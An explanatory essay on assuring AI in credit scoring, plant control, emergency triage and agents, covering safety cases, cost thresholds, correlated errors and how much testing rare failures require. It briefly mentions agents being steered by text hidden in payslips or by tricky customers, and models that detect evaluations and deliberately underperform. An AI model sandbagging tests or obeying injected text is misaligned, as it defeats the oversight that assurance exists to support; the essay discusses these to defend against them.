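# AI in Credit Decisions, Industrial Control, Clinical Triage and Agentic Systems: Why Assurance Needs Are Highest There

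## What AI assurance is and the four uses compared here

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use, so that other people can justifiably rely on it. How much evidence they need depends on the use. If a film recommender gets 5% of its suggestions wrong, a viewer occasionally has to give up on a film and pick another. If a triage tool, which rates how urgently patients arriving at an emergency department need care, has the same error rate, a patient having a stroke may be left in the waiting room.

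The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance, a term that came from accountancy, as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. It accepts a smaller range of checks for low-risk uses than for high-risk ones. Credit decisions, industrial control and clinical triage all need the larger range. So do many AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and changing things outside themselves.

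### Accuracy, testing and compliance

Two tools with the same error rate can make very different errors. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 50 of them need urgent care. A tool that rates every patient as non-urgent has an error rate of 5% and misses all 50 urgent patients. These errors are false negatives, which are cases that are there but go undetected. A more cautious tool catches all 50 but wrongly flags 50 others, so its error rate is also 5%. Its errors are all false positives, meaning that it flags cases that are not there. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that adopt agents, warns more generally that an overall accuracy score can hide a small set of unacceptable errors.

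Accuracy also depends on where it is measured. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values and recommends test data that represent the conditions of expected use. A triage tool's high score on records from a children's hospital is weak evidence of its accuracy for patients in their eighties.

Testing is narrower than assurance. NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a future standard treats testing as one of several evaluation methods, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring something. It separates two purposes of evaluation. Verification checks whether the developer built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system does what its intended use requires. For a model, validation means checking it on data or in settings that its developers did not use to build it. Because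 validation depends on the intended use, it requires knowledge of the user, which a company selling one product to fifty hospitals may not have.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish three jobs: testing generates data, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and an authority, usually outside the test team, decides whether to put the system into service. That authority weighs need, cost and schedule as well as the evaluation. These terms are not fully settled. When NIST released its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it was still inviting comments on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean.

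Assurance covers more than legal compliance. The UK government lists the compliance audit as one assurance technique alongside others such as risk assessment, bias audit and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement). A lender can hold every document its regulator asks for and still use a credit score that no longer predicts repayment. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also distinguish assurance from audit. In their usage, an audit looks mostly at a finished system's results, while assurance also examines how people designed, built and deployed the system, and starts early enough to influence that work. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both.

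### The structure of an assurance argument

Engineers in dangerous industries usually set out such evidence in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry limits the claim of safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". The claim therefore holds only under the operating conditions it covers, which include the users, inputs, equipment and surroundings.

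The core structure is the same across the field. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for assurance vocabulary, bases assurance on claims supported by argument and evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts, and the argument as the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

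*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes an evaluation method not yet tested in the field, uses the example of a shop's refund agent to show how testers can miss a weak control when they count only completed tasks. The figures in this version are invented.

| Part | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot pay out more than £100 on any one order unless a member of staff approves it. |
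| Operating conditions | Version 3 of the agent, whose only route to money is the shop's payment server, answering web-chat customers, some of whom will try to trick it. |
| Evidence | Testers sent the server 2,000 unapproved requests that broke the limit, some of them split into smaller sums. The server rejected them all. |
| Argument | Ordinary code on the server adds up the payments for each order and enforces the limit, so the text that the model produces makes no difference. |
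| Independent check | A security firm with no stake in the launch repeats the tests and searches for a way around the server. |

The strength of this case depends mostly on the argument linking the evidence to the claim. If the limit were only a sentence in the model's instructions telling it never to refund more than £100, two thousand refusals would support the claim far less well, because the next customer might word a request in a way that no tester had tried. Richard and colleagues worry most about this kind of gap, where claims and evidence are both present but nobody has examined the step between them. The claim also covers only the size of a payment. Showing that the right customer gets it would need a separate claim and evidence.

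The tests include split payments because somebody asked how the claim could be false. A method called Assurance 2.0 requires its users to ask that question. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that users of the method write counterarguments, or "defeaters", into the case and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This guards against the usual temptation to collect only supporting evidence.

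The other weakness is that evidence goes out of date. If version 4 of the agent can also issue gift cards, the shop can lose money even though the server's limit still works. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the version that the evidence describes. Srivastava proposes giving every piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Feakins and colleagues say a safety case should run from the start of development until the system is retired. They use "paper safety" for a case written only to rubber-stamp a system.

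The independent check exists because the people who built a system usually want it to launch. Kim and colleagues therefore assign it to assessors outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. They tried their procedure on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and report that it found problems specific to each. They also interviewed six outside experts about the procedure. The two trials are encouraging but limited evidence, because the people who designed the procedure ran both. Hiring an outside assessor also doesn't guarantee a good check. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that the quality of the services on sale is unclear and that client firms are often unwilling to hand over the information assessors need.

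### From input to consequence

All four uses follow the same chain, which a loan application illustrates. The input is the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. The model's output is an estimate of, say, an 8% chance of default. The lender's threshold is 10%, so the applicant passes. The action is paying out the money, and the consequence is that the borrower repays or falls behind. The feedback is that outcome, which goes into the data for the next version of the model. An agent has a plan of several steps in place of the lender's threshold.

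A wrong output early in the chain need not hurt anyone. Suppose a triage tool rates 2% of patients as less urgent than they are, and nurses notice three out of four of these mistakes. Then 0.5% of patients go on to wait with a wrong rating, and only some of them come to harm. Srivastava writes the general relation, for one kind of failure in a given system, as

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity of that harm

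where P(harm | failure) is the probability that a failure leads to harm after all the safeguards have acted. Tests of the model alone bear on the first factor. The second needs tests of the safeguards, in this case of how often busy nurses really do notice. The formula also leaves out harm that involves no failure at all, such as the harm from a system that works as designed in the hands of someone who misuses it.

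The same gap makes results after deployment hard to interpret. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the action a model recommends can differ from the action people approve or carry out, so the outcome can't be credited to the model alone. If patients do well after a hospital installs a triage tool, the reason may be that the tool is good or that nurses are overruling it.

When a decision depends on a threshold, the model's calibration matters, and accuracy does not measure it. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among applicants to whom it gives an 8% chance of default, about 8 in 100 default. A model can rank applicants in the right order and still be poorly calibrated. If the true risk is always double the stated risk, the ranking is still correct, but a lender that meant to stop at a 10% chance of default will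 lend to people whose chance is as high as 20%.

A model's inputs also change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. A boiler controller trained on dry fuel will miscalculate the heat from a wet delivery, even though its software hasn't changed. This is one reason NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound.

Sometimes the system causes the shift itself, through the feedback link. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how decisions based on a model's earlier predictions determine the data for its next round of training, which changes the data's statistical properties. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommender started with an unbiased model, but each positive decision raised the chance of a positive outcome by 20% and each negative decision lowered it by 20%.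 Retraining on those outcomes pulled the model away from people's real preferences. After about 10,000 steps, its predictions had settled roughly 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for the other. For a viewer, this means more films like one they clicked on once and did not enjoy. The problem is harder for a lender, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

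### The four uses

In credit decisions, the model receives an applicant's financial details, usually with a file from a credit bureau, and produces a score or a probability of default. The lender's rules turn that number into an approval, a refusal or a price, often without any employee looking at the individual case.

An industrial controller receives sensor readings such as temperature, pressure and flow many times a minute or faster, and produces a setting for a valve, pump or heater. In some plants an operator decides whether to apply the setting. In others the equipment applies it automatically, and by the time a person notices a bad setting the pressure has already changed.

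In clinical triage, a model uses symptoms, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and sometimes a nurse's notes to assign an urgency level. In an emergency department, a nurse or doctor acts on it. With a symptom checker on a phone, the patient acts on it, and may have no way of telling that the advice is wrong.

An AI agent takes in a goal and whatever it encounters while pursuing it, including web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote. It produces a series of tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out, often with no person in between. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (the model together with its memory, tools and control loop) and the deployed system, which adds other agents, human operators and their organisation. Evidence about the model does not automatically apply to the agent or the deployed system. The researchers' review of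 240 documented testing practices found eight assumptions behind established methods, all of which are less reliable for agents. Two of them are that the thing under test behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current.

Credit, industry and medicine are fields of work, whereas an agent is a type of system that can be used in any of them. A hospital could use an agent to collect a patient's history before triage, and a plant could let one adjust settings overnight. A bank whose agent reads payslips and passes the figures to a scoring model needs evidence both that the score predicts repayment and that text hidden in a payslip cannot make the agent change the figures.

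## What makes a failure costly

The same error can do little or great harm, depending on when someone catches it. Suppose the bank's agent copies a false income from a payslip. If a clerk spots it before the money goes out, correcting it takes a few minutes. If nobody notices until the borrower stops paying a year later, the bank loses most of the loan and the borrower has a debt they could never afford.

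The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (European Union, 2024). Severity, read broadly, covers six factors that are easier to judge separately: how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it, whether anyone can undo it, how fast it develops compared with how fast people can react, how many people it reaches at once, how soon somebody notices the error, and whether the person harmed chose to run the risk. The table compares the four uses with a film recommender on these factors. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and an unusual deployment could change any of them. An agent's permissions are what its credentials and tools technically allow it to do, regardless of its instructions.

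| Factor | Credit decisions | Industrial control | Clinical triage | AI agents | Film recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High: a wrong refusal can cost a family a home, and a wrong approval can leave them in debt | Very high: a fire or toxic release can kill | Very high: a patient with a stroke can die waiting | Depends on permissions: anything from a clumsy email to a deleted database | Very low: someone wastes part of an evening |
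| Reversibility | Partial: the lender can change its mind, but the house may have gone to another buyer | Low: an operator can reset a valve but not a burst vessel | Low: brain tissue that dies during the wait does not recover | Mixed: a backup restores a file, but the owner may never get a payment back | Complete: the viewer picks another film |
| Speed relative to human reaction | Slow: an applicant often has days to query a refusal | Fast: pressure can pass a safe limit before an operator has read the alarm | Moderate: minutes to hours, so staff have some chance to look again | Fast: an agent can make dozens of tool calls before its owner reads about one | Irrelevant: nothing gets worse while the viewer thinks |
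| People affected at once | Many: one faulty score applies to every applicant | Varies: a crew, or a town downwind | One per error, but the fault recurs with every similar patient | Depends on permissions: one user, or all of a firm's customers | Millions, each of them trivially |
| How soon someone notices | Late or never: the lender cannot see whether people it refused would have repaid | Usually soon: instruments raise alarms, unless the sensor itself is faulty | Hours if the patient gets worse in the waiting room, perhaps never if they go home | Varies: a crashed website is obvious, a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is not | At once: the viewer is bored |
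| Whether the person chose the risk | Partly: applicants choose to borrow, but not how the lender scores them | Workers partly, neighbours not at all | Hardly: very ill people go to the nearest emergency department | The owner did, but the people whose data it handles usually did not | Yes, and they can ignore the suggestion |

These factors multiply more than they add. A film recommender reaches more people at once than any emergency department, but its reach hardly matters because a bad recommendation does almost no harm to each person. The factors also depend on one another. For example, a lender can reverse a wrong refusal only if somebody discovers the mistake.

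Unlike the other factors, choice affects who may decide that a risk is acceptable, rather than the size of the loss. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on the levels of risk from such plants that workers and the public should tolerate. He thought the evaluation should be based on public opinion.

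### Expected loss and the threshold for acting

To compare options, an analyst can list everything that might happen, multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

expected loss = (probability of outcome 1 × its cost) + (probability of outcome 2 × its cost) + …

Srivastava's formula for a single kind of failure gives one term of this sum. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies the same idea to individual decisions. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

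The rule leads to a threshold. Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Referring the patient is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false positive). Not referring is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C(false negative). Referring is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C(false positive) ≤ p × C(false negative)

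which rearranges to p ≥ p*, where

p* = C(false positive) / (C(false positive) + C(false negative))

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as making a needless referral, the threshold for referral is p* = 1 / (1 + 99), so the triage tool should refer anyone with at least a 1% chance of an emergency. For a film recommender, suggesting a film the viewer dislikes is about as bad as leaving out one they would have enjoyed. The threshold is then p* = 1 / (1 + 1), so the recommender should suggest any film the viewer is at least 50% likely to enjoy.

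It is hard to determine how much worse one type of error is than another. One method infers this ratio from people's choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. In this analysis, that threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Professionals disagree about such ratios. In Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, clinicians from different countries chose risk thresholds between 5% and 40% for advanced surgery on a possibly cancerous ovarian tumour. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a 40% threshold means accepting three for every two.

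Public bodies still have to choose a threshold. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the English health service, uses a 3% risk of cancer for most urgent referrals, while few of its earlier recommendations went below 5%. By the formula, 3% corresponds to treating a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a needless referral. NICE chose 3% because it wanted earlier diagnosis, and it weighed the expense and clinical drawbacks of referring more people rather than starting from that ratio.

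The threshold for acting also depends on whose costs are counted. Elkan discusses a German credit dataset whose publishers set the cost of lending to someone who defaults at 5 and the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid at 1. With these costs, the bank should refuse a loan once the risk of default reaches 1/6, or about 17%. Elkan objects to assigning a cost only to wrongful refusals, since any refusal leaves the bank with the same cash, but correcting this does not change the threshold. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 2, and that cost is counted, the total cost of the error is 3 and the threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5%.

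### Why equal accuracy can mean unequal harm

The two triage tools from the earlier example each made 50 errors on 1,000 patients. At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the tool that missed all 50 emergencies has a total cost of 4,950, while the cautious tool, with 50 false positives, has a total cost of 50.

Van Calster and colleagues warn against choosing a clinical model by its accuracy for a related reason. Unless the decision threshold happens to be 50% or the share of patients who have the condition, a model with wrong probabilities can score higher on average than one with the right ones. They recommend reporting a measure such as net benefit, which gives credit for each true positive and deducts false positives at the rate that the threshold implies:

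net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p* / (1 − p*)

Here n is the number of patients. At a 1% threshold, the tool that flags nobody scores zero and the cautious tool scores 0.0495, equivalent to finding 49.5 emergencies per 1,000 patients with no needless referrals. Referring every patient scores 0.0404, so the cautious tool adds the equivalent of finding about nine more emergencies per 1,000. A vendor that compares its tool only with doing nothing hides the fact that most of the benefit is available without AI.

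Expected loss has its own weakness when losses are rare and extreme. One plant controller might waste £100,000 of product every year, while another wastes nothing but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an explosion that costs £1 billion. Both have an expected loss of £100,000 a year. The owner can budget for the waste, but the explosion would bankrupt the firm, so it couldn't recover the loss in later years, and would kill people who never shared in the savings.

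The expected loss from an explosion is also hard to estimate reliably. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year rather than 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is £1 million a year. Twenty years of operation would probably not reveal the difference, because the chance of no explosion in that time is 98% at the higher risk and 99.8% at the lower one. A separate limit on the probability of the worst outcome handles this better than an average does, because savings elsewhere cannot offset a breach of the limit.

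### When many institutions make the same mistake

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only 0.1% of those applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all buy the same model and set the same cutoff, all three refuse the same 10%. Each lender's own error rate is 10% either way, so a lender that validates only its own model will not detect the difference.

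Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, the overall quality of decisions can also fall. In their model, two firms take turns hiring one candidate each, and each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a shared, more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second takes the next name on the same list, errors included, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent estimate. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

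Evidence from commercial systems supports the worry that every system will fail some of the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and sentiment. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' systems all failed on 12.9% of recordings. Given each system's error rate, the figure would have been about 2.7% if their errors were independent. Some recordings may be harder than others, which would explain part of the gap. Improvements did little for the worst-served cases, since only about 10% of a system's gains fell on items that the other systems had also got wrong.

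The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US firms with no single screening vendor, and found that its rejections were consistent with independent decisions. Shared data may explain some of the difference, since pymetrics reused a person's test results for 330 days. Lenders that use the same credit bureau file run a similar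 risk of rejecting the same people, even if their models differ.

Buying models from different vendors gives less protection than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against a third by chance. The paper also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. Those models are old now, but the more accurate ones shared more errors, even across companies, so newer models may well be no more independent.

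The shared component can be an interface rather than a model. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, Li (2026) had small language models act as borrowers and choose from a menu of three actions: borrow more, repay or do nothing. Markets where every borrower saw "borrow more" first ended with 58% more debt than those where every borrower saw "repay" first. When Li applied a price shock to the final accounts, write-offs were about four times as large in the "borrow more" markets. No loan went bad in the simulation itself, and larger models may react less to menu order.

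In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm across firms changes who ends up without a job, but not how many people do. They extend this to lending, reasoning that creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. They also note that the loss of quality in the two-firm model is modest and occurs only under particular conditions.

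How reassuring this is depends on how lenders behave. A lender that wants to lend a fixed sum will replace a refused applicant with someone else. One that refuses everyone above a 10% default risk may not, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed cutoffs make a shared algorithm more exclusionary. They leave medicine to future work, and the argument about replacement does not carry over easily, because missing a stroke at one hospital does not lead another hospital to find one. A patient who seeks a second opinion from a hospital with the same tool may get the same mistake again.

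### The comparison with current human performance

A hospital that spends a year validating a triage tool relies on its nurses in the meantime, and nurses miss strokes too. If the tool is better, some patients will die because of the delay. Delaying a better system also does harm at a plant that keeps an error-prone manual procedure, or at a lender whose staff turn away people who would have repaid. This objection to long validation is right that a new system should be compared with current practice, not perfection.

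People do not always fail independently either. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' results on a set of skin images were more alike than the models' results, but only the models' results became more alike on darker skin. A comparison can therefore favour the tool overall but count against it for one group of patients.

In an invented case, 100 of 10,000 patients have an emergency. Nurses miss 10 of the emergencies and needlessly escalate 900 other patients. The tool misses 6 and needlessly escalates 1,500. If a missed emergency counts as 99 times as bad as a needless escalation, the nurses' errors total 1,890 and the tool's total 2,094, so the tool does worse although it misses fewer emergencies. The tool does better only if a missed emergency counts as more than 150 times as bad. Anyone who claims that a tool beats people therefore needs figures on both kinds of error for the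 tool and for the people, along with a defensible ratio for weighing one kind against the other.

A fair comparison also requires the triage system and the nurse to assess the same patients, and somebody has to establish the right answer independently, for instance from later diagnoses. If the nurse's rating is used as the right answer, the comparison can't detect the nurse's errors. Establishing the right answer is particularly hard in credit, because nobody can observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. For an industrial controller, the baseline is the existing control system together with its operators. For an agent, it is an employee who does the same task with the same access.

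Usually, though, the choice is between nurses alone and nurses with the tool. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, describes net clinical benefit as the value of model-assisted decisions over standard care. That benefit can't be calculated from separate error rates for the nurses and the tool. If the hospital escalates a case whenever either raises a concern, it will still miss 6 emergencies if all 6 of the tool's misses are among the nurses' 10, but none if the two sets of misses don't overlap. The hospital needs case-by-case records of which emergencies each missed, and then a trial of the two working together, because nurses may check less carefully once they have a tool.

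A triage trial needs enough patients to measure how often the system misses emergencies. If one patient in a hundred has an emergency, a trial of 500 would include about five emergencies, far too few to tell a 10% miss rate from a 6% one.

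## How much testing a rare failure requires

A triage tool can catch every emergency in a trial and still be poor, because a short run of successes may be luck. Suppose the tool misses any given emergency with probability p. It catches one with probability 1 − p and, if the cases are independent, catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect score is good evidence that the miss rate is below p only if a tool with that miss rate would rarely achieve one. By convention, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

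(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983 and applies it to safety tests of AI models.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 1,000 trials a week |
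|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | About two days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 weeks |
| Below 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 57 years |

If a tool catches 50 emergencies out of 50, its vendor may advertise a sensitivity (the share of emergencies caught) of 100%. By the same formula, the test shows with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is at least about 94%, since 0.05^(1/50) = 0.942. A tool that misses one emergency in 17 would get the same perfect score nearly 5% of the time. If one patient in a hundred has an emergency, a test with 50 emergencies takes about 5,000 patients. To show that a tool misses no more than 1 emergency in 100, testers need 299 emergencies if they allow no misses and 473 if they allow one.

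The 95% confidence level means that a system that fails more often than claimed would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. This differs from the probability that a system that passed is good enough, which also depends on what people had reason to believe about it beforehand.

Modest claims take few tests to support. If a hospital knows that its nurses miss 10% of emergencies, and a tool catches 29 emergencies in a row, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than the nurses do.

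### Why real tests establish less

Two teams that define failure differently could report very different failure rates from the same log, so they have to agree on a definition before they count. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a failure definition, the operating conditions and the evidence. "The refund agent is 99.9% reliable" could mean that it finishes 999 tasks in 1,000, or that it pays the wrong customer once in 1,000 orders. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action as a failure even when the final answer is right, and they count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person.

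The trials also have to be independent, and tests of AI systems often reuse the same material. Suppose testers write 60 patient cases and put each to a chatbot in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's sex, as researchers did with ChatGPT Health. That makes 960 answers. But if the chatbot misunderstands one case, it will probably get several of its variants wrong, so the later variants add less information than new cases would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965:

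effective sample size = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per case and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. With m = 16 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 8.5, so the 960 answers provide as much information as about 113 independent ones. If all 960 were correct, the testers could claim a failure rate below 2.6%, rather than the 0.3% they would get by treating all the answers as independent.

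The guess of 0.5 falls within the range of correlations measured in two studies. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, asking each model about each item ten times. On the main part of their test, the correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Those were exact repeats, and reworded variants should agree less. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which put 120 prompts to four models five times each, found a correlation of 0.258. Across that range, the 960 answers would be equivalent to between 64 and 197 independent ones. If every answer is correct, there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so testers have to use a figure from elsewhere.

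Even a large, independent sample may not represent the cases a system will meet in use. A triage tool might pass 30,000 neatly written test cases and still fail with patients who forget to mention their chest pain. Kaur also raises the problem of models that can detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform in it. If a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, thousands of trials without a failure may all reflect that single change in behaviour, and running more will not help.

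### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, uses the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

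Butler and Finelli then found that the obvious shortcuts also require too much testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years. Another is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But separate teams make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, much as lenders with different models can refuse the same applicants. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would take as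 long as the original test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by calculating how likely a program that has not yet failed is to keep running without failure. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000. The software may be superb, but its owners cannot know that until it has been in service for a very long time.

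Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explain that this work set no fixed limit on the claims that can be supported, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence its owners can collect. They reject its occasional citation as proof that nobody can support a claim better than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Twenty years later, they still thought some requirements lay well beyond what could be supported.

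### Starting from prior evidence

Developers already have some evidence about a system before they test it, because they have analysed the design, run simulations and perhaps built similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with test results, but it normally needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and an assessor who invents one may introduce unjustified optimism. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief and the calculation uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with it.

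One example is a self-driving car whose owner wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

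The saving in the first case comes from the prior evidence. The most pessimistic distribution puts the remaining 10% of belief right at the human rate, where clean miles have the least power to rule it out. A car that bad would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car that met the goal would have a 99% chance. Weighing 0.9 × 0.99 against 0.1 × 0.47 gives 95%, so the miles raised the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. The method makes this reliance on prior evidence explicit, but it leaves open how anyone becomes 90% confident in so low a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one source of this confidence is simple safety mechanisms that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

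### What survives a change

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets a strict rule that a test supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. This rule is hard for AI products to meet. To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, a triage tool must be tested on about 30,000 emergencies, which takes three million patients if one in a hundred has an emergency. A supplier that updates its model every few months will have to restart the count long before then. Pan and colleagues propose a milder rule, close to Srivastava's, that after a change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow, the owner retests only what the change affects.

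Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the evidence from an old version still counts when the new version is probably no worse. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The requirement can rise because the assessor's strong belief about the old design has been replaced by a weaker one, that the new version is no worse.

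A change in operating conditions can require nearly as much new testing. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car driven in the same city, first in winter and then in summer. Even with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The researchers object both to reusing old evidence in full and to discarding it, but their figure suggests that discarding it is often the smaller mistake.

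### Harder and faster tests

Engineers can load a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will and, if it holds, infer that it will hold under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this inference fails for software, which breaks on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. They regard stress testing as a good way to find bugs but not to estimate reliability, which it does poorly.

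Kaur is more hopeful, arguing that the value of a hard test depends on how well it separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The attack is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 as convincingly. If the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio drops from nine to 1.5. The weakness of this argument is that the rates are illustrative. To know the real ones, a tester needs a collection of models already known to be safe or unsafe, which hardly exists for rare and catastrophic failures.

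Testers also have to convert the results of stressed tests back into a failure rate for normal use. Suppose one fuel delivery in 1,000 is wet, and a boiler controller passes 3,000 tests with wet fuel. Its failure rate on wet fuel is then below 1 in 1,000, so wet fuel contributes less than one failure per million deliveries. Establishing this with ordinary deliveries would take a thousand times as many tests. But the wet-fuel tests don't cover the other 999 deliveries in every 1,000, where the controller may have a fault that nobody thought of.

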